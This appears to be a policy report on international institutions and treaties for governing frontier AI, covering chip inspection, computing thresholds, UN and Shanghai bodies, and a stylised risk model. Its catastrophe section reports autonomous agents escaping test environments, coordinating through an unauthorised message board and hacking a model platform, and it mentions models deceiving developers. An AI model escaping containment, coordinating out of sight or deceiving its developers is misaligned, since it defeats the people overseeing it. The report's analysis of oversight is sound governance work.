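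Courts could apply the right to life to a frontier model now, but only if a suitable case reached them. Once the AI convention is in force, the conference of the parties could quickly recommend reading the convention's testing provision to cover dangerous capabilities, but this would not be binding. An amendment would need approval from the Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party, so one government could block it. Willing states might do better with a protocol, since the convention's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. The convention itself took about two and a half years to go from an expert paper outlining it in December 2021 to adoption in May 2024, and it still needs ratifications to enter into force.

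The AI convention relies on national bodies to check compliance, and a party can leave on a little more than three months' notice. Human rights law has a precedent for stronger checks. Since a European convention against torture entered into force in 1989, an independent committee has visited prisons and police stations and interviewed detainees in private. Its members may enter any place where the authorities hold people. States could write a protocol giving AI evaluators similar access to data centres and unreleased models, though the evaluators would need technical staff that the torture committee does not have. If a government ignores the committee's advice, the most the committee can do is make a public statement.

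## Separate AI institutions: designs, first attempts and the arguments

A new AI institution could employ the technical evaluators that Europe's anti-torture committee and most other treaty bodies lack. Its founders could write its powers for AI models, but they would still have to persuade governments to grant those powers. Since 2025, governments have created a UN scientific panel, a UN forum and a China-led organisation for AI, but they have not announced that any of the three can test a model or stop its release. Researchers have proposed much stronger bodies.

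### Four institutions for different jobs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies tasks that may need international cooperation and groups them into four model institutions. Several of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such institutions would affect directly.

| Model | Main job | Precedent | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
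| Commission on Frontier AI | expert reports on benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | little research to draw on, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | safety standards, help in applying them, possibly monitoring | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency | keeping up with the technology, persuading states to join |
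| Frontier AI Collaborative | access to advanced AI for countries that lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | spreading dangerous technology, poor infrastructure in member countries |
| AI Safety Project | technical safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | getting access to companies' models, drawing researchers away from developers |

Only the governance organisation could run the sample obligation, and its founders would have to decide how closely it monitors compliance. The lightest method is for governments to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. A stricter method is to check whether each government regulates properly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities this way, and countries can refuse flights from those with poor oversight. The strictest method is to inspect data centres, which Ho and colleagues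 expect to be the hardest to agree on.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an AI version of the aviation model in 2023. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), an international body would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Under the sample obligation, the body would check whether a developer's home government enforces the halt, without needing to see the model. This protects commercial and military secrets, but it gives other countries little protection if the home government itself wants an early release.

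Ho and colleagues leave open whether new or existing organisations should take on these tasks, so their paper is better evidence about what an institution would need to do than about whether it should be separate.

### A treaty that starts at a computing threshold

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published since 2023 and recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which strict duties apply only above a threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test models, would do most of the work:

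1. The institutes set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, and revise it over time.
2. Above the threshold, an institute or another public body evaluates the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
3. If the institutes conclude that the risk is unacceptable, the state makes the developer pause.
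4. Governments track chips, require cloud companies to report large customers and accept inspections, which an international body might carry out.

The threshold counts the arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns) and 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments it learns from) needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. This model would exceed Trager's threshold of 10²⁴ but not the 10²⁵ that the campaign group PauseAI proposes and the EU AI Act also uses.

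Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, partly because of better algorithms. The institutes would have to either keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more developers each time, or add other measures of danger.

The proposed treaty covers most of the sample obligation and goes further in one respect, because its pause applies during development and so covers models that a company uses only internally. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models. Scholefield and colleagues argue that governments should start incident reporting before any treaty, as groundwork, since people may accept strict rules only after seeing concrete harm.

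The evaluations are the weakest part of the design. In 2024 Britain's institute acknowledged that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, points out that poor results are easier to interpret than good ones. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help a novice make a pathogen, but one that answers them well may not help much either. Because results would often be unclear, the burden of proof matters. The proposed treaty places it on the developer, who must convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable. If the institutes applied this standard strictly, they might clear very few models.

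The treaty would also rely on mutual recognition, because security rules might prevent each institute from examining other countries' models in depth. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined, so the two countries would have to trust each other's evaluators.

### Inspecting chips as the nuclear agency inspects uranium

In the proposals modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, chip makers would report their sales to a registry. Inspectors could compare the registry with customs records and use satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared data centres. They could then make routine visits and inspect suspicious sites at short notice.

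A chip count tells inspectors how much training a site could do. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

In 90 days the site could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and it could reach a threshold of 10²⁵ in less than three days. The count therefore shows that the site is large enough to matter, but the same chips can also answer customers' questions. To find out how the chips were being used, inspectors would need the site's records or monitoring devices in the chips. Scholefield and colleagues say such devices need more research and might require replacing or modifying chips already in use.

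The nuclear agency gradually gained the powers that make it attractive as a model. Its statute entered into force in 1957, but inspectors gained broad access to most countries' nuclear material only through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. In 1997 the agency's members approved a stronger inspection agreement, which each country may choose to accept. An AI agency could also start small and grow. But the nuclear agency needed four decades and a serious failure to gain its current powers, and the proposals for AI would give inspectors strong powers from the beginning.

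### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has created something close to the first of the four models. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They write one report a year summarizing existing research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The panel has no mandate to test models.

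This resembles the climate panel's role, but the experts have less research to draw on. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that 234 scientists had drawn on 14,000 papers for a recent climate assessment, while there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. That research has grown since, but AI systems change within months, so an annual report can be out of date when it appears.

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and civil society discuss subjects from safety to open-source software, and two co-chairs write a summary. The Assembly asked for staff support "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. The resolution contains no procedure for adopting binding rules.

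According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the first co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, finished with an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where its co-chairs will have the harder task of seeking "common understandings" among governments on priorities. The article argues that universal membership gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every government will accept.

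The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. In the session that starts in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". The ministry mentions no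 power to test models, inspect developers or stop a release.

The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, the Beijing news site Qianlong reported. By November there were 38 signatories.

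China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's text of the decision. Three days later, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to approve it. He said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, and spoke of moving it towards full operation, so it was still being set up.

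This focus is closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative's than to an inspectorate's. It may suit countries that have few AI companies and want access to the technology. For the sample obligation, the main benefit so far is that one of the two leading AI powers has accepted treaty commitments to an AI organisation. If the organisation's members later wanted to add testing, they could negotiate it there.

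### What leaders asked for in the autumn of 2026

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a call for control of frontier models. The Finnish president's office listed 20 countries and the European Commission as supporters that day, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan had also signed the Shanghai agreement, so governments do not have to choose between the two groups.

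The call is for UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. It combines both approaches but does not settle how they would fit together. Convening states would not necessarily stop a developer, since governments could meet and agree on nothing.

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he wanted rigorous testing before deployment and an institution that could do some of what the telecommunications and nuclear agencies do, but for AI. He thought it was too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake.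 He seems to have meant a halt to AI development in general, so his view is compatible with holding back a single model that has not passed its tests. Turkey's president also asked for a common legal framework.

The Norwegian and Finnish call is for mandatory testing by companies, but it proposes only that governments "explore" an institution. Garekar overstates this by describing the call as a demand for binding government oversight.

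The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were not on the September list. Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The text published by Government.nl does not create an institution. The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by an existing international network of evaluation bodies. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, keep them in a shared public repository and give whistleblowers safe channels for reporting. These measures would help evaluators compare models, and a future institution could take them over.

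American officials oppose global governance of AI, and their science adviser said so to the Security Council in September, but the government has not refused all talks. Garekar mentions early efforts by the United States and China to set up a dialogue on AI safety. China supports international institutions and has founded one, but the work it has announced is mainly about development. Neither government has publicly committed to letting foreign evaluators hold back its companies' models.

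The table compares these bodies and texts with the sample obligation.

| Body or text | States taking part | United States and China | Tests models | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | all UN members | both, though the United States voted against the panel's membership | no | no |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | China only | no plan announced | no plan announced |
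| Paris Declaration | 9 | neither | signatories support independent evaluation | no |
| Institution in the September call | 20 countries and the European Commission asked for it | neither asked for it | would enable verification | would convene states |
| Conditional treaty | none yet | needs both | yes | yes, through national governments |

### Power and efficiency

Cihon, Maas and Kemp's 2020 paper remains the fullest comparison of one central AI institution with many scattered ones. It identifies two main advantages of centralising.

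One is political power, because a body with authority over a whole subject can influence governments and other organisations more than several partial bodies can, as the WTO does in trade. Cihon and colleagues contrast this with the internet, where technical standards, crime, human rights and warfare have separate forums. The UN's Internet Governance Forum discusses all of these but has no mandate to negotiate agreements or even to consolidate principles. A central AI body could also study where the technology is heading and act on its findings, while a forum can only pass them on.

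The Global Dialogue shows that handling a whole subject in one institution does not by itself give that institution power. It covers nearly every civilian use of AI and is open to every government, yet it has about as much authority as the Internet Governance Forum. The WTO is powerful because governments accepted binding rules and penalties. The argument for centralising is strong if states are ready to accept the same for AI, but it gives them no reason to do so.

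The other advantage is efficiency. When many bodies work on AI, each has to hire scarce experts, and small countries and campaign groups cannot afford to attend every meeting. In 2026 a government that wanted to follow AI diplomacy needed people in Geneva and Shanghai in July, New York in September, and Paris and Geneva in November. A central institution would save money only if it replaced some of these meetings. So far the Shanghai organisation has added more meetings, while the UN at least schedules its Dialogue next to conferences that many delegates already attend.

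Efficiency matters more in testing, because few people can evaluate a frontier model well and deep access is hard to secure. A shared team could serve countries that could not build their own. Some duplication is still worthwhile, because a second team may find a danger that the first missed.

### Brittle institutions

The first objection to a central institution is that it is slow to set up and hard to change. Cihon and colleagues add that a central institution's failure does more damage, because no other body is doing the work. Their example of resistance to change is the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to reform who takes part and how it makes rules. They also cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. A single institution lets lobbyists focus on one target, but having many forums can also favour the powerful,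 since a large company or country can send people to all of them.

The Shanghai organisation weakens the claim that new institutions are slow to set up. China went from proposal to signed agreement in less than a year, though it publicly asked little of the members. Governments would probably bargain much longer over an institution that could halt their companies' products.

How easily a separate institution can adapt depends on its founding text. States can make the institution expire unless members renew it, they can schedule regular renegotiation, or they can build it in parts that can be replaced separately. The General Assembly did something similar when it made its two AI bodies subject to review. The proposed conditional treaty would let technical institutes revise the threshold, so governments would not have to ratify a new number each time. However, requiring renewal also gives opponents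 a regular chance to end an institution that works.

The risk that a bad institution will block a better one is harder to design around. If states founded an AI agency with no access to models, its members could cite it as a reason to reject any stronger proposal. Cihon and colleagues consider a poorly designed central body worse than fragmentation for this reason. The UN bodies carry less of this risk than an agency would, because a two-day meeting is clearly not a system of inspections.

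### Depth and participation

A central AI institution would also face the trade-off that Scott Barrett described for environmental treaties. Cihon and colleagues think it would probably have to give up either strict rules or wide membership, and the countries that lead in AI are among those most likely to resist strict rules.

The Global Dialogue fits this pattern because it includes every UN member and imposes no duties on them. The Paris Declaration doesn't, because it has few members and still isn't binding. A small group can agree on strict rules more easily than a large one, but only if its members want them.

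One way around the problem is to split the rules into separate treaties. Cihon and colleagues describe a proposal to do this for military AI, with separate treaties on testing standards and liability, for example, so that powerful states could accept some and refuse others. The sample obligation would be harder to divide. The United States and China might accept incident reporting long before they accept a halt, and reporting alone would be useful, but a state that only reports incidents could still let its developers release an untested model.

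Another way is to make membership more valuable. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties were more effective when they covered trade or finance and had means of enforcement. Ho and colleagues suggest offering members access to advanced AI or computing power, though the two leading AI powers need these least.

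### The case for working with existing bodies

Several researchers think governments should improve the institutions they have. Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in a 2024 article for strengthening the existing regime complex, with an expert body that would informally identify common goals and connect the organisations. In their Carnegie Endowment forecast of a regime complex, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect different groups of states to join different bodies and to begin with non-binding agreements. Cameron Kerry and three co-authors, in a Brookings Institution essay, defended a network of governments, companies and experts as more adaptable than a central agency.

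Their positions differ, but they rely on much the same premises:

- governments will not create a powerful new institution soon;
- existing bodies can do much of the work if they coordinate;
- voluntary agreements can prepare the way for binding ones.

The events of 2026 support the first premise if the emphasis is on "powerful". Governments quickly founded a new organisation, but neither of the countries with the most leading developers has accepted outside control over model releases. Supporters of a single agency can reply that feasibility changes, as it did after Chernobyl, and that it helps to have a design ready. That is a good reason to keep drafting, but it does not show that governments should wait for the agency before doing anything else.

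Some evidence supports the second premise. Scholefield and colleagues note that the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024, without any treaty. The Paris signatories want to extend this kind of cooperation. Such cooperation works among governments that trust one another and with companies that agree to take part. If a company refuses, a network can do nothing unless the company's own government intervenes.

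The third premise holds in some fields and not in others. In 1989 the UN Environment Programme and the FAO started a voluntary scheme that gave countries a say before they received certain hazardous chemicals. Governments turned it into the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, which entered into force in 2004. The Internet Governance Forum, by contrast, has met since 2006 without leading to a treaty. The chemicals scheme gave governments a specific procedure to turn into law. The Paris evaluation framework could provide such a procedure for AI if its signatories agree on tests and thresholds, but a general discussion of responsible AI would give treaty drafters little to use.

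A network would also struggle with the halt because it has no way to settle a dispute over clearance, while a single institution with exclusive jurisdiction would. This is the clearest advantage of a central body for the sample obligation. Because the task is narrow, states could let one institution decide on clearance and leave research, training and technical standards to others.

### How long a treaty takes

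The five treaties below took between two years and several decades. Total time runs from the start of talks to entry into force.

| Treaty | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 1954 | October 1956 | July 1957 | about 3½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | about 17 years |
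| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | about 2 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | never | almost 33 years so far |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | about 10 years |

The five cases show which stages of treaty-making took longest, though they are too few to show how long an AI treaty would take. For the chemical weapons treaty, negotiating the text took most of the time, partly because Cold War rivals could not agree on inspections. Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol and the nuclear test ban in less than three years each, but both were then delayed because too few of the necessary states ratified them.

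The rules for entry into force greatly affected whether and when these treaties took effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear technology, and nine are missing, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect until Russia joined. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute required only 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States.

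The drafters of an AI treaty would face a harder version of this choice. If they required both the United States and China to ratify, either country could keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone. Without requiring either, the treaty could enter into force quickly but cover few of the developers it was meant for. The nuclear agency's compromise worked because no single country on the list was essential, which is not true of frontier AI.

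Cihon and colleagues also say that talks on new technology go slowly when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when some states and companies know far more than others. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, so talks would probably take longer than the Montreal Protocol's two years.

States can sometimes start work before a treaty enters into force. Signatories of the test ban set up a preparatory commission in 1996 that has built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Governments that signed an AI treaty could likewise begin sharing incident reports and building a joint evaluation team while they waited for ratifications. However, the test-ban commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected site until the treaty is in force. An AI body in the same position could warn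 governments about a dangerous model but could not require anyone to withhold it.

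## Which option can carry rules against catastrophic risk

Non-binding warnings may be enough for many AI harms, because governments can correct their rules after the first mistakes. They might not get that chance after a catastrophe. A catastrophic-risk provision, meaning a rule to prevent AI from causing mass death or irreversible loss of human control, therefore needs more from the treaty regime that contains it than a rule on benefit decisions or product safety does.

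### Three kinds of catastrophe

The first danger is misuse, in which someone who wants to kill many people uses an AI model to make a pathogen or another weapon, and the model works as its user intends.

In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot stop it. Small versions have already happened. The Center on International Cooperation describes one that the UN's scientific panel examined. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during testing, so a rule that took effect only when a developer released a model would have applied too late.

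The third danger is escalation between states, which could start when one country's AI system does something that another country mistakes for an attack, or gives its own commanders a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, but a military that had automated his job might have treated the report as real.

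### What a rule would need

A rule against catastrophic risks has to cover every developer able to build a dangerous model, including military laboratories and companies that publish their models' weights. Few developers can build one now, but Ho and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware could eventually put harmful systems within reach of many more actors.

Several proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above a second, higher computing threshold, so inspectors would have one main site to watch. One draft treaty adds a third threshold, at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, above which nobody could train a model. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips could do that much training in about a week, so this ban would be very strict.

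Rival governments also have to trust the checks. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they add that rival powers could share an interest in safe systems. A model's score on a standard set of questions can change with the wording of the prompts, which gives a suspicious government an easy reason to reject the result. Luca Righetti, as Scholefield and colleagues report, suggests a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon with a model's help. Evaluators could give the model to one group and not to another, use harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps, and compare how far each group got. A government would find it hard to dismiss a large difference between the groups, whoever ran the trial.

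Computing thresholds have to change quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argue for revising them as often as every couple of months. A rival proposal would have treaty members meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise them. Even the Montreal Protocol's binding adjustments took about eight months to enter into force, so members would probably have to let a technical body set the thresholds. Domestic law has precedents for this, such as the EU AI Act, which leaves revisions of its threshold to the European AI Office.

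The rule also needs to let somebody order a halt within days in an emergency, without a conference. The head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency even if the affected country disagrees, but the declaration leads only to recommendations, whereas an AI halt order would have to be binding. Since a false alarm could cost a developer a lot of money, the drafters might let the halt lapse after two weeks unless members confirmed it.

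Finally, the penalty for breaking the rule must outweigh what a state expects to gain. This is difficult if a government thinks the most capable model will give it a lasting military advantage, because lost exports would seem small by comparison. The penalty must also come early enough to help prevent a catastrophe, for example when a state is found to have concealed a training run.

### The weakest participant

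Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* classifies global goods by how countries' efforts combine. Some, such as a stable climate, depend on total effort, so each tonne of carbon dioxide a country avoids emitting helps, whatever its neighbours do. Others depend on the effort of the country that does least.

Suppose five states make efforts that score 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10. If total effort counts, the result is good, at 37 out of 50. If the outcome depends on the weakest participant, the result is 1, and the other four states gain nothing by raising their scores to 10, so they would do better to help or press the fifth.

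Smallpox eradication was a good of the second kind. A country that stopped the disease at home still had to vaccinate while the virus circulated elsewhere. Other countries could safely stop routine vaccination only after the last naturally occurring case, in Somalia in 1977. Foreign governments therefore had a direct interest in paying for the campaign in poor countries, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War.

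Preventing misuse of AI comes closest to depending on the weakest participant. A terrorist group can choose its model, so strict safeguards in four countries achieve little if a developer in a fifth publishes an equally capable model without any. Preventing loss of control depends more on total effort, because each developer adds its own chance of an accident and can reduce the total risk by taking more care. But it can also come to depend on the weakest participant if risky projects move to the country with the loosest rules, or if a developer outside the rules forces the others to hurry. Preventing escalation depends mainly on the few governments that might fight each other, so strict rules in Norway would do little to prevent a crisis between the United States and China.

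Smallpox eradication was also easier because the last countries with the disease wanted to be rid of it. Somalia needed money and technical help to do so. Such help might not persuade the last country outside a halt on frontier AI models, which might prefer to stay out and overtake the others while they waited.

Clubs of like-minded states can agree on strict rules among themselves, but they have a serious problem with misuse, because guarding against it also requires the countries least inclined to join.

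### How the hosts compare

The table sets out what each host could contribute against the three dangers.

| Host | Misuse for mass-casualty weapons | Loss of control | Escalation between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade agreements | importing countries can require tests and stop sales, which puts a cost on breach | the same, but models in internal use escape | almost nothing |
| Arms control treaties | nearly all states covered, with trusted inspectors for chemical and nuclear material but not for software | nothing until a weapon is involved | limits on autonomous weapons, if no party objects |
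| Environmental law | a duty to assess and warn, if it extends to software | the same, with annexes as a model for quick changes | almost nothing |
| Human rights treaties | a duty to prevent foreseeable deaths, with a court in Europe that can order urgent measures | the same, but the AI convention leaves out most research | little, because the AI convention excludes defence |
| Separate institution with a strong statute | could meet all five needs if the United States and China joined | the same, including models in internal use | could run a notification system, but would struggle to check military models |
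| UN and Shanghai bodies as they stand | a place to negotiate, without checks or a trigger | the same | the UN bodies exclude military AI |

Existing treaty regimes are best suited to rules against misuse, because states have already banned the weapons that AI could be misused to build. These regimes would still need evaluators and a way to deal with a government that did not test its AI systems.

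Embedding does much worse against loss of control. Each existing regime applies only where there is a trigger, such as a weapon, a sale, physical damage or a person whose rights a state has violated. A model that deceives its developer inside a closed data centre may involve none of these until it is too late to stop it. A separate institution could define its powers by what a model can do and act before anything else had gone wrong.

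Neither option is especially well suited to preventing escalation. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963 without creating a new organisation. The American and Chinese governments seem to be trying something similar. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had discussed a possible "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Such a mechanism could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not prevent the accident itself.

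A separate institution is therefore the better option for the design of the rule. But unlike the existing treaties, the strong version in the table does not exist, and how much this matters depends on how long states would take to build it.

### Ten years with weak, strong or no rules

A simple model shows the price of waiting. Its numbers are invented to make the arithmetic clear and are not a forecast.

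Suppose five states can build dangerous models. Without rules, each has a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Shallow rules, such as incident reporting and loosely worded testing duties, reduce this to 1%. Deep rules, such as the full sample obligation, reduce it to 0.2%. The chances are independent, so the chance that all five states get through a year safely is:

- without rules, 0.98⁵ = 0.9039;
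- under shallow rules, 0.99⁵ = 0.9510;
- under deep rules, 0.998⁵ = 0.9900.

The chance of ten safe years is the product of the chances that each year is safe, and the ten-year risk is one minus that product. The results below use unrounded figures.

| Plan | Chance of ten safe years | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.9039¹⁰ = 0.3642 | about 64% |
| Shallow rules after one year | 0.9039 × 0.9510⁹ = 0.5751 | about 42% |
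| Deep rules after six years | 0.9039⁶ × 0.9900⁴ = 0.5241 | about 48% |
| Deep rules after three years | 0.9039³ × 0.9900⁷ = 0.6886 | about 31% |
| Shallow rules after one year, deep rules after six | 0.9039 × 0.9510⁵ × 0.9900⁴ = 0.6755 | about 32% |

Deep rules leave about a fifth of the yearly risk that shallow rules leave, but they leave more risk over the decade if they take six years to arrive. The two options leave equal risk if deep rules take about five years. Adopting shallow rules first and deep rules later reduces the risk almost as much as getting deep rules in three years.

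The ranking depends heavily on some of the assumptions, and the most important one for choosing between embedding and building is that every state joins. If one of the five stays outside the deep rules that start after three years, the risk rises from 31% to 39%. If two stay outside, it rises to 47%, which is higher than under shallow rules that cover everyone after one year. Even these figures are optimistic, because the model assigns all five states the same risk, although the two most likely to stay outside have most of the leading developers.

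The benefit of shallow rules is also an assumption. If they reduced each state's yearly chance of a catastrophe only from 2% to 1.8%, adopting them before the deep rules would lower the risk from 48% to 45%, or three percentage points instead of about fifteen. A sceptic could defend this smaller effect, because no study has measured how much a reporting duty or a loosely worded testing duty lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe.

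The yearly chance of catastrophe may grow as models become more capable. If all the chances doubled from the sixth year, shallow rules after one year and deep rules after six would give about the same result, 55%. The case for taking time to write good rules is stronger when more of the danger lies in later years.

The assumption that the five states' risks are independent matters less to the comparison. A single flaw or stolen model could affect several states at once, so it would be wrong to count five separate chances. If all five states shared a single 2% annual chance, the ten-year risk without rules would fall to 18%, but the plans would rank in the same order.

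### The Security Council's shortcut

Treaties are slow partly because each state has to consent separately. The UN Security Council can avoid this step because all 193 member states have already agreed, under the UN Charter, to carry out its decisions. A binding decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. Charter obligations also outrank other treaties, so a government that blocked an untested model on the Council's orders would have a strong defense against a trade complaint.

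The best precedent is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It dealt with a weakest-participant problem, since the main weapons treaties bind governments and many countries lacked adequate laws against private traffickers. Early in 2004, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. A factory in Malaysia had made parts for his network.

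The resolution requires every state to do the following:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain these weapons;
- pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using them, or from helping others to do so;
- secure materials that could be used to make them, and control exports, borders and financing.

President George W. Bush announced the idea to the General Assembly in September 2003, and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) contrasts this speed with the slower pace of treaty-making. The Council can move even faster after a shock. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered all states to act against the financing of terrorism.

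Resolution 1540 may already apply to some AI models. Its controls cover "related materials", which include technology on a country's own control list that someone could use to design or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a government listed the weights of models that can help with pathogens, it would arguably have to secure them and control their export. The United States briefly listed some weights in 2025. But each government writes its own list, so a country that listed no models would have no such duty.

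### Twenty-two years of reporting

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 quickly, but reporting by states has been slow. The Council set up a committee to follow progress and called on states to report, but did not require them to. According to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*, first reports were due by 28 October 2004. Mozambique's report brought the total to 185 by March 2022, more than 17 years after the deadline. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* of November 2025 gave the same total, with eight states yet to report.

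States tell the committee which laws they have or plan to pass, but the committee has no inspectors to check whether states enforce those laws. When its chair called full implementation "a long-term task", 39 states had submitted voluntary action plans. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office, reports as progress that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have national export control laws. This is progress, but the duty to control exports has applied to all eleven since 2004 or since they joined the UN.

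The committee also has trouble doing its own work. In March 2026 it had no chair because the Council had not appointed one for the year, so the United States gave the annual briefing as Council president. Several Council members asked for vacancies in its group of experts to be filled. In *The United Kingdom reiterates its call*, the UK government complained that objections from some committee members had kept the experts from attending events on implementation. An AI committee run the same way could lose its evaluators whenever one government wanted to slow it down.

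On the other hand, the resolution has lasted. The Council created the committee for no more than two years and has since extended its mandate to November 2032. States have passed laws, trained customs officers and offered help to governments that lack expertise. These measures are useful against traffickers, who need time and physical goods, but less useful against a model that a developer could release next month.

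### Fifteen governments as lawmakers

Some governments objected in 2004 to the way the UN Security Council had made the law. According to the Council's record of the debate, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, shared the resolution's central objective but argued that a body of fifteen states could not legislate for the world, particularly when five of them had nuclear weapons and a veto. Pakistan then voted for the resolution.

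The drafting of Resolution 1540 gave critics more reason to complain. The five permanent members negotiated the text among themselves for months before the ten elected members or the public saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes the resolution as a code of conduct that the permanent five could accept. They could accept it largely because it targeted non-state actors and did not restrict their own arsenals.

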